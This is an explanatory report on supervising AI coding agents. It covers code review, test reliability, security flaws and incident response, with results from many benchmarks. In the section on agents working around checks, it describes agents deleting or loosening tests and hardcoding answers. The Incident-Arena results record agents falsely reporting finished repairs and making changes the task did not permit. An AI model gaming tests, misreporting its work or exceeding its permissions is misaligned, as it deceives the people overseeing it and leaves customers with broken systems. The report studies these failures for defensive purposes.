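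The change can also be made smaller at the planning stage. If the plan is to fix the calculation and tidy up the surrounding code, those should be two pull requests, so that a reviewer can tell which lines are meant to alter refunds. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to be modestly larger than merged ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a program to check 1,210 merged bug fixes for quality problems, and found that some agents' fixes had more problems mostly because their changes were larger. Agents don't necessarily keep changes small unless someone asks. In Java projects, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found a median of 93 changed lines in pull requests made with agents and 52 in human ones.

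While the agent works, the main thing to look for is scope drift, where the task gradually turns into a different or bigger one. An agent fixing refunds might decide that the order records are poorly structured and start reorganising them. Drift is worse in long sessions, because each correction can rest on an assumption the agent made several corrections ago. If the agent has misunderstood something fundamental, it is usually better to stop it and return to the plan than to keep correcting it.

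Some developers automate part of this checking with hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed points. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after every edit and passes any failure to the agent before it can build more code on the mistake. The hook runs every time, whereas a model may ignore a written instruction in a long session.

When the agent has finished, the reviewer reads the diff. It helps to start with the list of changed files, since an unexpected file is the quickest sign that the agent has strayed from the plan. The reviewer then reads the tests, which show which cases the agent considered, and then the code. The reviewer should question any change outside the plan, even if it looks like an improvement. Working code may also contain duplication or unused parts, which make the next change harder.

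A second agent can review the diff before a person does. Developers get more useful comments when they ask for separate passes, such as one for security and one for missing tests. Some use a model from a different company, hoping it will catch problems the first one missed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. An AI reviewer's comments need checking too, and 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

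The reviewer also runs the program, because reading the code isn't enough. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests can't guarantee that. For the refund bug, a developer can place a few orders in staging, pay for them in odd combinations and return some of the items. A performance change needs measurements on realistic data before and after. Such measurements would have exposed the fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* that made nothing faster.

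A developer may be able to fix a small error found in review faster than they could describe it to the agent. For larger errors, the developer instructs the agent again and checks the new version, including the parts that were right before. A mistake that keeps recurring is better caught by a test or an automatic check than by repeated review comments.

Finally, the team merges the change in a way it can undo. The retailer could turn on the new refund code for one customer in a hundred, compare the payouts with the old calculation, and then extend it to everyone. Any database change the fix requires should be a separate step, because restoring the old code won't restore the old records. The days after the merge deserve particular attention, because in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week.

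### What supervision costs

All this takes time from people who have other work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools.

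The company nearly reached its target after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The gains were greatest in newer repositories and close to zero in old ones.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat.

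That last result may mean that much of the old review was unnecessary, in which case the company saved time at little risk. Or the lighter review may have missed errors that take longer to surface, such as code that works but that nobody can safely change next year. He and colleagues can't tell which is true. They also note that the exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so other companies should probably expect a smaller gain.

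Human review is also declining elsewhere, though not evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests in AI developers' open repositories received a formal review from someone other than their author. The rate was steady at about 80% for requests without signs of AI and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors who operated fleets of agents, however, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

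The amount of software that reaches customers also grows less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. With autonomous agents added to the earlier tools, commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total usage didn't grow.

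Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. If A is the AI's effort and H is human effort, both count equally and both start at 1, then an elasticity of 0.25 gives

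output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because everything then waits for people. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are. A team in this position gains more from making review easier than from starting another agent.

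Older studies disagree on whether AI speeds developers up. In the METR trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, which used tools from early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. He and colleagues cite other controlled experiments in which people finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools and developers' experience with them have changed. A team that wants to know whether agents save it time should measure the hours it spends on briefing, review and repair.

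### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Supervised collaboration depends on reviewers being able to judge code, which most of them learned by writing it. If agents take over the writing, reviewers may gradually get worse at finding errors. In the cost model, the share of errors caught, d, would fall while review time stayed the same.

Some evidence supports this worry. Research cited by He and colleagues indicates that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code. According to the same literature, this ability is concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widens the gap between them and others. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. Code review has also helped colleagues learn from each other, which doesn't happen when a reviewer approves without comment.

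However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. At the company He and colleagues studied, junior and senior developers had similar gains in output, and the rate of reverts stayed flat, so it shows no sign so far of declining judgement.

Neither side has directly measured how writing less code affects a person's ability to review it. The experiment tested code, not reviewers who had written very little for two years. Reverts reveal a loss of skill only if somebody finds the errors. The evidence of skill erosion is more relevant, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers of agents' code get worse, or whether practice at reviewing makes up for less practice at writing.

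In the discussions that Park and colleagues read, one developer regularly rewrites a risky function without the agent to keep a mental map of the code. Others write the difficult architectural parts themselves, or follow the agent's work closely enough to explain it afterwards. These precautions use up some of the time that delegation saves, so they make most sense for code where a missed error would be expensive, such as code that handles refunds.

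A company can also repeat the test with planted errors every quarter to see whether reviewers who no longer write much code catch a smaller share of the errors over time. If they do, that would be a reason to give them back some of the agent's work.

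## How wrong code passes its checks

As agents write more code, reviewers depend more on tests to find out whether it works. But tests check only some of what a program does. If the retailer's refund code passes 50 tests, a developer still has to assume that it handles every combination of order, payment method, discount and earlier return that those tests don't cover.

Passing tests are least reliable as evidence that code is correct when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent reads "refund the customer" as a refund to the credit card, when the company meant store credit. It writes code that refunds the card and a test that checks for that refund. The test passes because both contain the same misreading.

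A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of an agent's changes are wrong, that its tests catch a share c of the wrong ones, and that they never fail a correct one. The chance that a change is wrong although it passes is then

0.2(1 − c) / [0.8 + 0.2(1 − c)]

Suppose a code change has a 20% chance of being wrong before it is tested. If the tests catch 90% of wrong changes, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If they catch half, a pass lowers it to 11%. If they mostly repeat the agent's misreadings and catch only 10%, the chance is still 18% after a pass, so the developer has learned almost nothing from it.

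### A failed lookup that returns 1.0

The retailer sells to British customers in pounds but keeps store credit in euros. When a customer returns an order for credit, the program looks up the exchange rate for that day. An agent writes the conversion:

```python
def to_euros(amount, currency, date):
    try:
        rate = rates.get(currency, date)
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    return round(amount * rate, 2)
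```

An exception is the signal a program raises when a step fails. Normally it would stop the refund and appear in the error log. Here the `except` line suppresses it, and the next line substitutes a rate that nobody chose. This keeps refunds working when the rate service is down, but the service publishes no rates at weekends, so the lookup fails every Saturday and Sunday.

The agent tests the function with a stand-in for the rate service that always returns 1.15, and the function correctly converts £100 to €115. A second test makes the stand-in fail and expects €100, to confirm that refunds still go through. That test passes too, but €100 is the wrong amount, so the test will fail as soon as a developer corrects the code.

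Suppose the pound stays at €1.15, and each weekend 40 British customers return orders worth £60 on average. They should receive an average of €69 each but get €60. Another 100 return orders on weekdays and get the right amount.

| Time since release | Total shortfall | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 weekend | €360 | Nothing, since every refund succeeds and the error log is empty |
| 4 weekends | €1,440 | Two customers query their credit, and support staff explain that exchange rates change |
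| 13 weekends | €4,680 | Store credit for the quarter is 3.7% too low, which the finance team also puts down to exchange rates |
| 15 weekends | €5,400 | A customer who returned identical items on a Friday and a Saturday sends in both receipts |

Correcting the code takes minutes. Somebody then has to find 600 wrong credits, recalculate them and write to the customers. This is possible only because the orders still record the original amounts in pounds.

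The error went unnoticed for so long because 1.0 is close to the real rate. With Japanese yen, a ¥10,000 return would have been credited as €10,000, and somebody would probably have noticed the same day. Without the invented default, the first Saturday refund would have stopped with an error, and a person could have decided whether to use Friday's rate or wait until Monday.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a similar failure in SymPy, a mathematics library. A bug made SymPy reject valid points because it wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check, but an AI tool called CodeStory switched it off in the mode where the bug occurred. The tests passed, even though SymPy no longer rejected points that do have imaginary coordinates in that mode.

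Other patches miss an edge case, an unusual input that the code should handle. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a setting that accepts fractions between 0 and 1 caused a crash. One AI patch made it work for some fractions but not others.

Slow data loss can become permanent before anyone notices it, because old backups are eventually deleted. For example, a nightly job might copy old orders to an archive and then delete the originals. If the copying step skips any order without a postcode, the job still finishes without an error, even if it loses 12 orders a night. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and notices the problem on day 50, it can't recover the roughly 240 orders lost in the first 20 days.

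### Passing, correct and mergeable

Most measurements of how often wrong code passes its tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The AI receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem, but not the project's other tests.

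Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on the patches that had passed grading from three tools (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). Of these patches, 7.8% failed, which is 4.5% of all attempts. One patch to the web framework Django changed how the program encoded session data, so the existing decoder could no longer read it. The test that exposed this was in a file the grader hadn't run.

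They then looked for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. A language model compared each patch with the human fix and wrote tests that one would pass and the other fail. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers examined a sample of 77 of these and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, without counting any of the undecided ones as errors. In 21 of the 77, the behaviour differed because the patch changed something the human fix had left alone, and in only four because the patch left something out.

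*SWE-Bench+* (2024) had already found incorrect fixes among 251 patches that passed the benchmark's original, larger version. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be overly strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A failing test is therefore worth checking before a developer tells the agent to make it pass.

Project maintainers, who decide what gets merged into the main code, require more of code than that it passes tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI patches as if they were real pull requests, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and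 accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On that scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the program or not solving the problem, so the gap includes a good deal of code that worked. The agents also could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer normally would. METR checked whether the grader was rejecting good work and found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems where the AI had failed the tests.

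The gap may be wider for larger changes. The human fixes in this study averaged about 17 changed lines. In an earlier study, where the fixes averaged more than 500 lines, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests that staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Their results are still a reason for reviewers to judge whether the team wants the code separately from whether it passes its tests.

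### When the agent works around the check

An agent can make tests pass without fixing the code. If it can edit the tests, it might delete a failing one or loosen its pass condition. It might also write code that checks for the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because a model in training may be rewarded for passing tests.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in 20 very large projects, such as porting a program to another language or building a working copy of a chat service. Each would take a skilled person an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The researchers then used a language model to help search the record of each run for signs of cheating.

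In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a bypass, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained one. None of the 132 submitted bypasses passed. The benchmark had several layers of defence, including hidden tests and limits on the agent's network access, and an adversarial agent had searched for loopholes beforehand.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% and MiniMax M2.7 in none. The harness also seems to matter. In a subset of failed runs that the researchers examined more closely, bypasses accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in a research harness called Terminus 2, compared with 24% in OpenAI's own Codex.

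The 10.2% is a lower bound, since the search could find only bypasses that left traces. The rate in ordinary work is probably different. It could be lower, because agents may be more likely to look for a way around a task they can't complete, and a refund bug is much easier than these projects. But a company that keeps all its tests in a folder the agent can edit has weaker defences than the benchmark did.

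An agent can also report that it has finished when it hasn't, without attempting a bypass. It may stop early or skip the check that would have exposed the problem. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs, and 524 showed some sign of inadequate checking. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had no bypasses among its failures, but 20% of them were caused mainly by poor checking of its own work, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

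The remedy is to check the result itself. If the agent reports converting 12,000 old orders, somebody can count the converted orders. Even an independent check can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) points to health checks that pass on a broken system.

### Security flaws in working code

Security flaws are easy to miss because the program works for everyone who uses it as intended. Suppose an agent builds a page where customers can look up an order by its number. The tests log in as a customer, open one of her orders and pass. They don't check whether she could open someone else's order by changing the number.

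*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each task asked the agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of a project that had once contained a vulnerability. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

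The six models produced working code for 73.6–91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models were Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 27 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt files, and ended with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used a library's default way of reading files, which gave whoever made an uploaded file too much control over the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe option.

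*DualGauge* (2025) describes why an agent's own testing often doesn't help. In the failed attempts it examined, models had usually included an incomplete defence. If the agent tests only for attacks it has already thought of, a partial defence can pass, and the agent then has no reason to revise it.

The models did best with flaws that careful coding prevents anyway, securing 34% of the attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. They did worse where the defence depended on an unstated rule, securing 18% of the attempts where the rule was about who may do what, and fewer than 1% where it was about which information to withhold. For the order page, it therefore helps to state that customers may see only their own orders, and to add a test that a customer who requests someone else's order is refused.

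A general reminder also helps, but not enough. Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated the tasks for four models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The combined rate rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points each for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, with little effect on whether the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one point.

Older models gained less from such prompts. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 186 feature requests from Python projects. With a general security reminder in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57% of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. When the researchers also had it identify likely weaknesses before it began, the secure share rose to 14.5%, but the working share fell to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's secure share reached 12.9% at best.

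One of the flaws in Claude's code would be hard to spot in review. Its password check for Django gave the right answer for every login, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password, instead of taking the usual time. An outsider could measure the difference and work out which usernames existed.

These rates are much too high to apply to ordinary code, because both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks where human developers had once written a vulnerability, and Wu, Ge and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. Still, the results suggest that passing functional tests is almost no evidence that code handling passwords, permissions or uploaded files is secure.

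### Which checks expose which errors

The easiest improvement is to run every test the project already has, which would have caught the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues found. The next is to have someone other than the agent write tests. Tests that a developer writes before the agent starts can't repeat the agent's misreading of the task, though they can contain the developer's own. *SWE-Marathon* gave agents visible tests for most of its tasks and used stricter hidden ones for the final decision. A company can do the same on a small scale by keeping a few acceptance tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them. For the currency conversion, one such test might check that a £60 return on a Saturday gives between €65 and €75 of credit.

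Property-based testing covers more inputs. The developer states a rule that should always hold, and a program tests it on hundreds of generated cases. For refunds, a useful rule is that no customer ever gets back more than they paid. Some rules miss errors, however. "Twice the pounds give twice the euros" holds even when the code wrongly uses an exchange rate of 1.0. "The credit for the same item changes by less than 5% from one day to the next" would expose that error, provided the test uses a rate table with gaps at weekends.

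Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the tests after each one. If they still pass, they don't check that part of the behaviour. This method finds weak or deleted tests, but not tests that expect the wrong thing. For example, if the tool changed the default rate from 1.0 to 2.0, the agent's second test would fail, so the conversion would look well tested.

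Comparing old and new code on real inputs, as PostHog did, would also expose the currency bug, because rerunning last month's returns through both versions would show a difference for every weekend refund. Such comparisons can find many differences that tests miss. When Wang and colleagues compared patches with the human fixes, they found that running all the developers' tests would have missed 83% of the patches that behaved differently. Two ordinary test-generating programs, tried on 133 of the patches, found no differences, while the comparison found them in 56. But a team fixing a bug has no finished human fix to compare with, and some differences from the old version are intended. Somebody has to decide which differences are errors, and the 51 undecided cases suggest that this can be hard even for researchers who have the correct fix.

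Static analysis means examining code without running it. Many tools can flag an `except` line that catches every error and reports none, so this is probably the quickest way to find the currency bug. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) uses static analysis alongside tests, and labels code "correct but suspicious" if it works and avoids the known vulnerability but triggers a new warning. Static analysis tools mostly match patterns, so they may raise false alarms, and they can't flag code that shows a customer someone else's orders unless somebody has written a rule against it.

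A second model can review the first one's work, but the two make many of the same errors. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 55% of those 113 tasks, but on only 15% of the 337 that Claude Fable 5 failed. If the six models tested had failed independently, all six would have failed on about 24% of the tasks, but all six failed on 56%. These figures measure writing code, and a model may do better when it only has to look for flaws. Still, a second model's approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's, and it is weakest where the defence depends on an unstated rule.

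Gradual release catches bugs that all of these checks miss, but only if the team monitors a quantity that the bug changes, and does so for long enough. The currency bug never raised the error rate, but a daily chart of euros credited per pound refunded would have shown it at once, falling from 1.15 on Friday to 1.00 on Saturday. For the archive job, the team could count the orders before and after each run.

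The timing of the trial matters just as much. If the retailer turned on the new conversion for one customer in a hundred on a Monday and extended it to everyone on Friday, the trial would include no weekend refunds. Even if it ran over a weekend, it would have about a two in three chance of missing all 40 affected customers. For this change, the team should include more customers from the start or rerun old weekend returns before the release.

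## Incident response: diagnosis and repair of live systems

Some faults get past every check, and others have nothing to do with new code. A disk fails, for example, or a payment provider changes its rules. Engineers speak of an incident when a live service is failing its users or about to. They have to repair the system while it runs, which is harder to delegate than a code change for several reasons:

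- The system keeps moving. Customers go on ordering, programs retry failed requests, and every attempted repair changes the evidence. The refund bug, by contrast, is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday.
- There is seldom a test for the right answer. Nobody can run a program beforehand that shows whether a repair will work, and a silent alert afterwards may only mean that the symptom has gone away for now.
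- Time is short. Half an hour of review costs little for a pull request, but during an outage it costs half an hour of sales.
- A wrong action can enlarge the outage. Restarting all the payment servers at once turns slow payments into no payments.

### The stages of a response

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of incident reports from services such as Microsoft Azure and GitHub. It describes four stages of incident response: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. The table below splits diagnosis into gathering evidence and finding the cause, and adds two stages that follow the repair.

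| Stage | What an agent can do | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is wrong | Look for patterns that fixed alert rules miss | Alert rules that people have set in advance |
| Triage: judging how serious it is and whose problem it is | Group related alerts, suggest a team | The on-call engineer |
| Evidence gathering | Search logs, measurements and recent changes | The agent, with read-only access |
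| Root cause analysis: finding the fault behind the symptoms | Offer competing explanations, with evidence for each | The engineer |
| Mitigation: restoring the service | Propose an action, or run one from an approved list | The engineer, except for actions on the list |
| Checking recovery | Measure the service, its queues and its data | The engineer |
| Written review | Draft the timeline | The people who were involved |

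A mitigation can restore a service without removing the root cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. If faulty code fills a program's memory until the program crashes, a restart is a mitigation and the faulty code is the root cause.

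### Detection, triage and evidence

Detection rarely needs an agent. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested ten automated methods on a stream of overlapping faults. One was a set of fixed rules with no language model, and it took a median of 167 seconds to detect a fault, about as long as the better agents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.)

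Triage is harder, because one fault can set off many alerts and several faults can set off the same alert. In the three applications Tian and colleagues used, 39–76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. The fixed rules linked 66% of the faults to a suitable group of alerts, and the best method that used a language model linked 78%.

Agents are most useful for gathering evidence. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, who uses Claude in his job on Anthropic's reliability team, which keeps Claude running, called it superhuman at observing a system. He said it can query many sources at once, write the queries with almost no mistakes and read logs as fast as they arrive.

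His best example is from New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 began returning internal errors. Claude found within seconds that the errors came from the code that processes images. It then checked some of the failing requests, and each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started at roughly the same time that night. Claude searched for similar accounts and found about 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. They had been created at a rate of nine a minute. Claude concluded, "stop looking at the 500s, this is fraud" (500 is the code for an internal error).

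Palcuie says that without the agent he would have filed a bug for another team and would not have called in the colleagues who deal with account abuse. The agent therefore improved the triage as well as the evidence. It used a file he had written on how requests travel through the system, and another that listed the company's most important data tables.

He recommends starting the agent as soon as the alert fires, so its findings are ready when the engineer reaches a computer five or ten minutes later. He gets good results from asking the agent to follow a single failed request through every service it touched, or to list everything that changed around the time the incident began.

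Palcuie gives no success rate, and he has a reason to favor Claude because he works for Anthropic, which sells it. That makes his criticisms of Claude more convincing. When people ask him whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he says no.

An agent can only diagnose an incident from the data it can access. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code through a series of real database incidents at a large technology company. Five of them involved interference between concurrent operations, and in all five the agent lacked access to data it needed. Its wrong guesses were reasonable given what it could see, but each one led to another release. Broad read access is an easy way to avoid such guesses, provided the data isn't too sensitive.

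### Why more traffic can be an effect

Palcuie's main example of failure is a broken cache. Servers that run a language model use a cache to store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they don't have to work them out again. If they lose these results, they suddenly have to process a large number of prompts again.

On his graphs of such incidents, the number of requests roughly doubles when errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he asked Claude what had happened, it said demand had risen and he should add servers. He says he corrected it six or seven times.

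Claude mistook a correlation for a cause. It attributed the errors to extra requests overloading the servers. But a broken cache produces both the extra requests and the errors, and the two lines on the graph look the same either way.

The online retailer could have a similar problem with its product pages. Suppose customers request 1,000 pages a minute. The cache supplies 800 of them, using one unit of work each, and the servers build the other 200, using ten units each.

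800 × 1 + 200 × 10 = 2,800 units

If the cache fails, the servers have to build every page.

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 units

The work has more than tripled with no increase in customers. Servers that can handle 5,000 units a minute will fail, and an agent that looks only at their workload and errors will ask for more servers. Doubling the number might just barely work, which would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis while the cache stayed broken.

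To tell the explanations apart, the engineer can check whether the number of customers has risen, how many pages still come from the cache, and which of these changed first. An agent can look up all three in seconds, but it may not do so unless somebody asks. Palcuie found that a note in Claude's instructions would fix the cache case but not the next confusion of the same kind. He also worries that new colleagues will simply believe the agent. (People make this mistake too, he says, usually by blaming the latest release.)

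### How often agents find the cause

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a related habit in all the agents it tested. They treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was noise, meaning a brief disturbance unrelated to the real fault. In several cases they came across evidence of the real fault and ignored it because it didn't fit their diagnosis. The benchmark has 90 problems, each with one or more faults in a running application. In runs with added noise, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 73% to 63% for Claude Code and from 70% to 59% for Codex.

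Unfamiliar faults were harder still. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28% of 13 problems with new types of failure. In one of these, a disk returned occasional read errors. The agents blamed the application's code and did not propose examining the disk in any run. The models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) are no longer the best available.

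*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on recorded data from 90 incidents. Three mid-priced models, run in simple harnesses that let them decide what to examine, named the right component first in 65–77% of cases. Published agents built specially for root cause analysis did so in 16–53% of cases, and methods without a language model in 6–39%. With stronger models, the simple harnesses reached up to 87%.

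The specialised agents did worse partly because their fixed procedures skipped decisive evidence. One of them couldn't read the logs if the procedure it had chosen didn't include that step. An agent should therefore have a lot of freedom while it investigates, which is safe as long as it can't change anything.

An agent can name the right cause without having the evidence for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 recorded cases, each with a map of the evidence that leads to the cause. Fu and colleagues cite its results as 0.76 for root-cause accuracy, the share of cases with the right answer, and 0.38 for evidence closure. They treat the second figure as a sign of poorly grounded diagnoses, so it is presumably the share of cases in which the agent gathered all the evidence its answer needed. If so, at least half of the correct answers lacked full support. An engineer can't tell a lucky guess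 from a sound diagnosis unless the agent shows her the evidence.

### The gap between diagnosis and repair

Even a well-founded diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) created 302 incidents in a demonstration shop and gave the recorded evidence to several language models. Each model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action and its target. A plan was valid only if it matched a repair the researchers had listed as correct for that incident, including details such as the new memory limit.

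The models that could retrieve related material did best, naming the faulty service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents. Yet even when they had both the service and the type of fault right, they chose an invalid action 39.5–62.0% of the time. In one incident, the cart service couldn't look up the network addresses of other services. Restarting a service doesn't fix that kind of fault.

Qi and colleagues took the correct diagnosis of every incident and applied a fixed rule, such as "if memory runs out, raise the limit". The rule produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time, only slightly less often than the best model, at 60.5%.

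These models chose a single plan from recorded data, so they couldn't test a fix and try another if it failed. Whether a plan counts as valid also depends on the researchers' labels. They created the faults with a tool that imposes symptoms on a healthy system. Clark and colleagues criticise this method because the only real remedy is to stop the tool. Still, when Qi and colleagues replayed one model's plans on the live system, all 146 valid plans restored the service.

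The agents that Clark and colleagues tested could retry, and they did better. After a correct diagnosis, they repaired the system in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. After a wrong diagnosis, they still succeeded in 22–62% of cases, either because a standard action happened to work or because they noticed that the failure persisted and investigated again. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts only take time in a test environment, but customers are exposed to each one in a real outage.

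Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, by Junming Chen and others, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of 106 database scenarios and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. A repair counted as safe if it fixed the fault without damaging anything else. *DiagDBench* (2026), which has 454 test cases annotated by experts, also reports that database agents have persistent limitations.

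### When to act before knowing the cause

An engineer doesn't always have to wait for a diagnosis. If the agent suggests undoing a recent release and rollbacks are easy, Palcuie advises rolling back and seeing whether the errors stop.

Suppose that a rollback takes 5 minutes and that finding and repairing the cause takes 60. If the rollback has a chance q of working and does no harm when it fails, trying it first means an average outage of

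5 + (1 − q) × 60 minutes

This is less than 60 whenever q is above about 8%, so even a long shot is worth trying. But if a failed rollback damages data and adds two hours to the outage, the average becomes

5 + (1 − q) × 180 minutes

Now q has to be above about 69%. The quality of the agent's diagnosis therefore matters much less for a harmless action than for one that can backfire.

### Repairs that fail after they seem to work

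*Incident-Arena* (Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a repair lasts. Its 20 tasks use three applications: an online shop, a business administration system and a workplace chat service. Each application runs under continuous simulated traffic, and the agent has an hour to repair it. Ten models, each at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task three times per level, for a total of 3,000 trials.

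A repair must pass two gates. The outcome gate measures speed, errors and completed requests for three minutes after the agent finishes, while traffic continues. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. An agent that empties a queue to silence an alert fails this gate.

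The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all levels, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the other eight models between 26% and 44%. Among the eight models with five levels of effort, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

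Fu and colleagues sorted the 1,948 failures into classes. A failure can fit several of the descriptions below, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Failures | Share of 1,948 |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or a repeat of the fault | 782 | 40% |
| The agent finished while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 39% |
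| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 | 23% |
| The agent never said that it had finished | 317 | 16% |

Many agents repaired one fault and missed another. On the 12 tasks with several faults, the agent's repair included only part of the reference solution in 595 trials. Only 15 of those trials passed, but in 549 of them the agent reported that the repair was complete.

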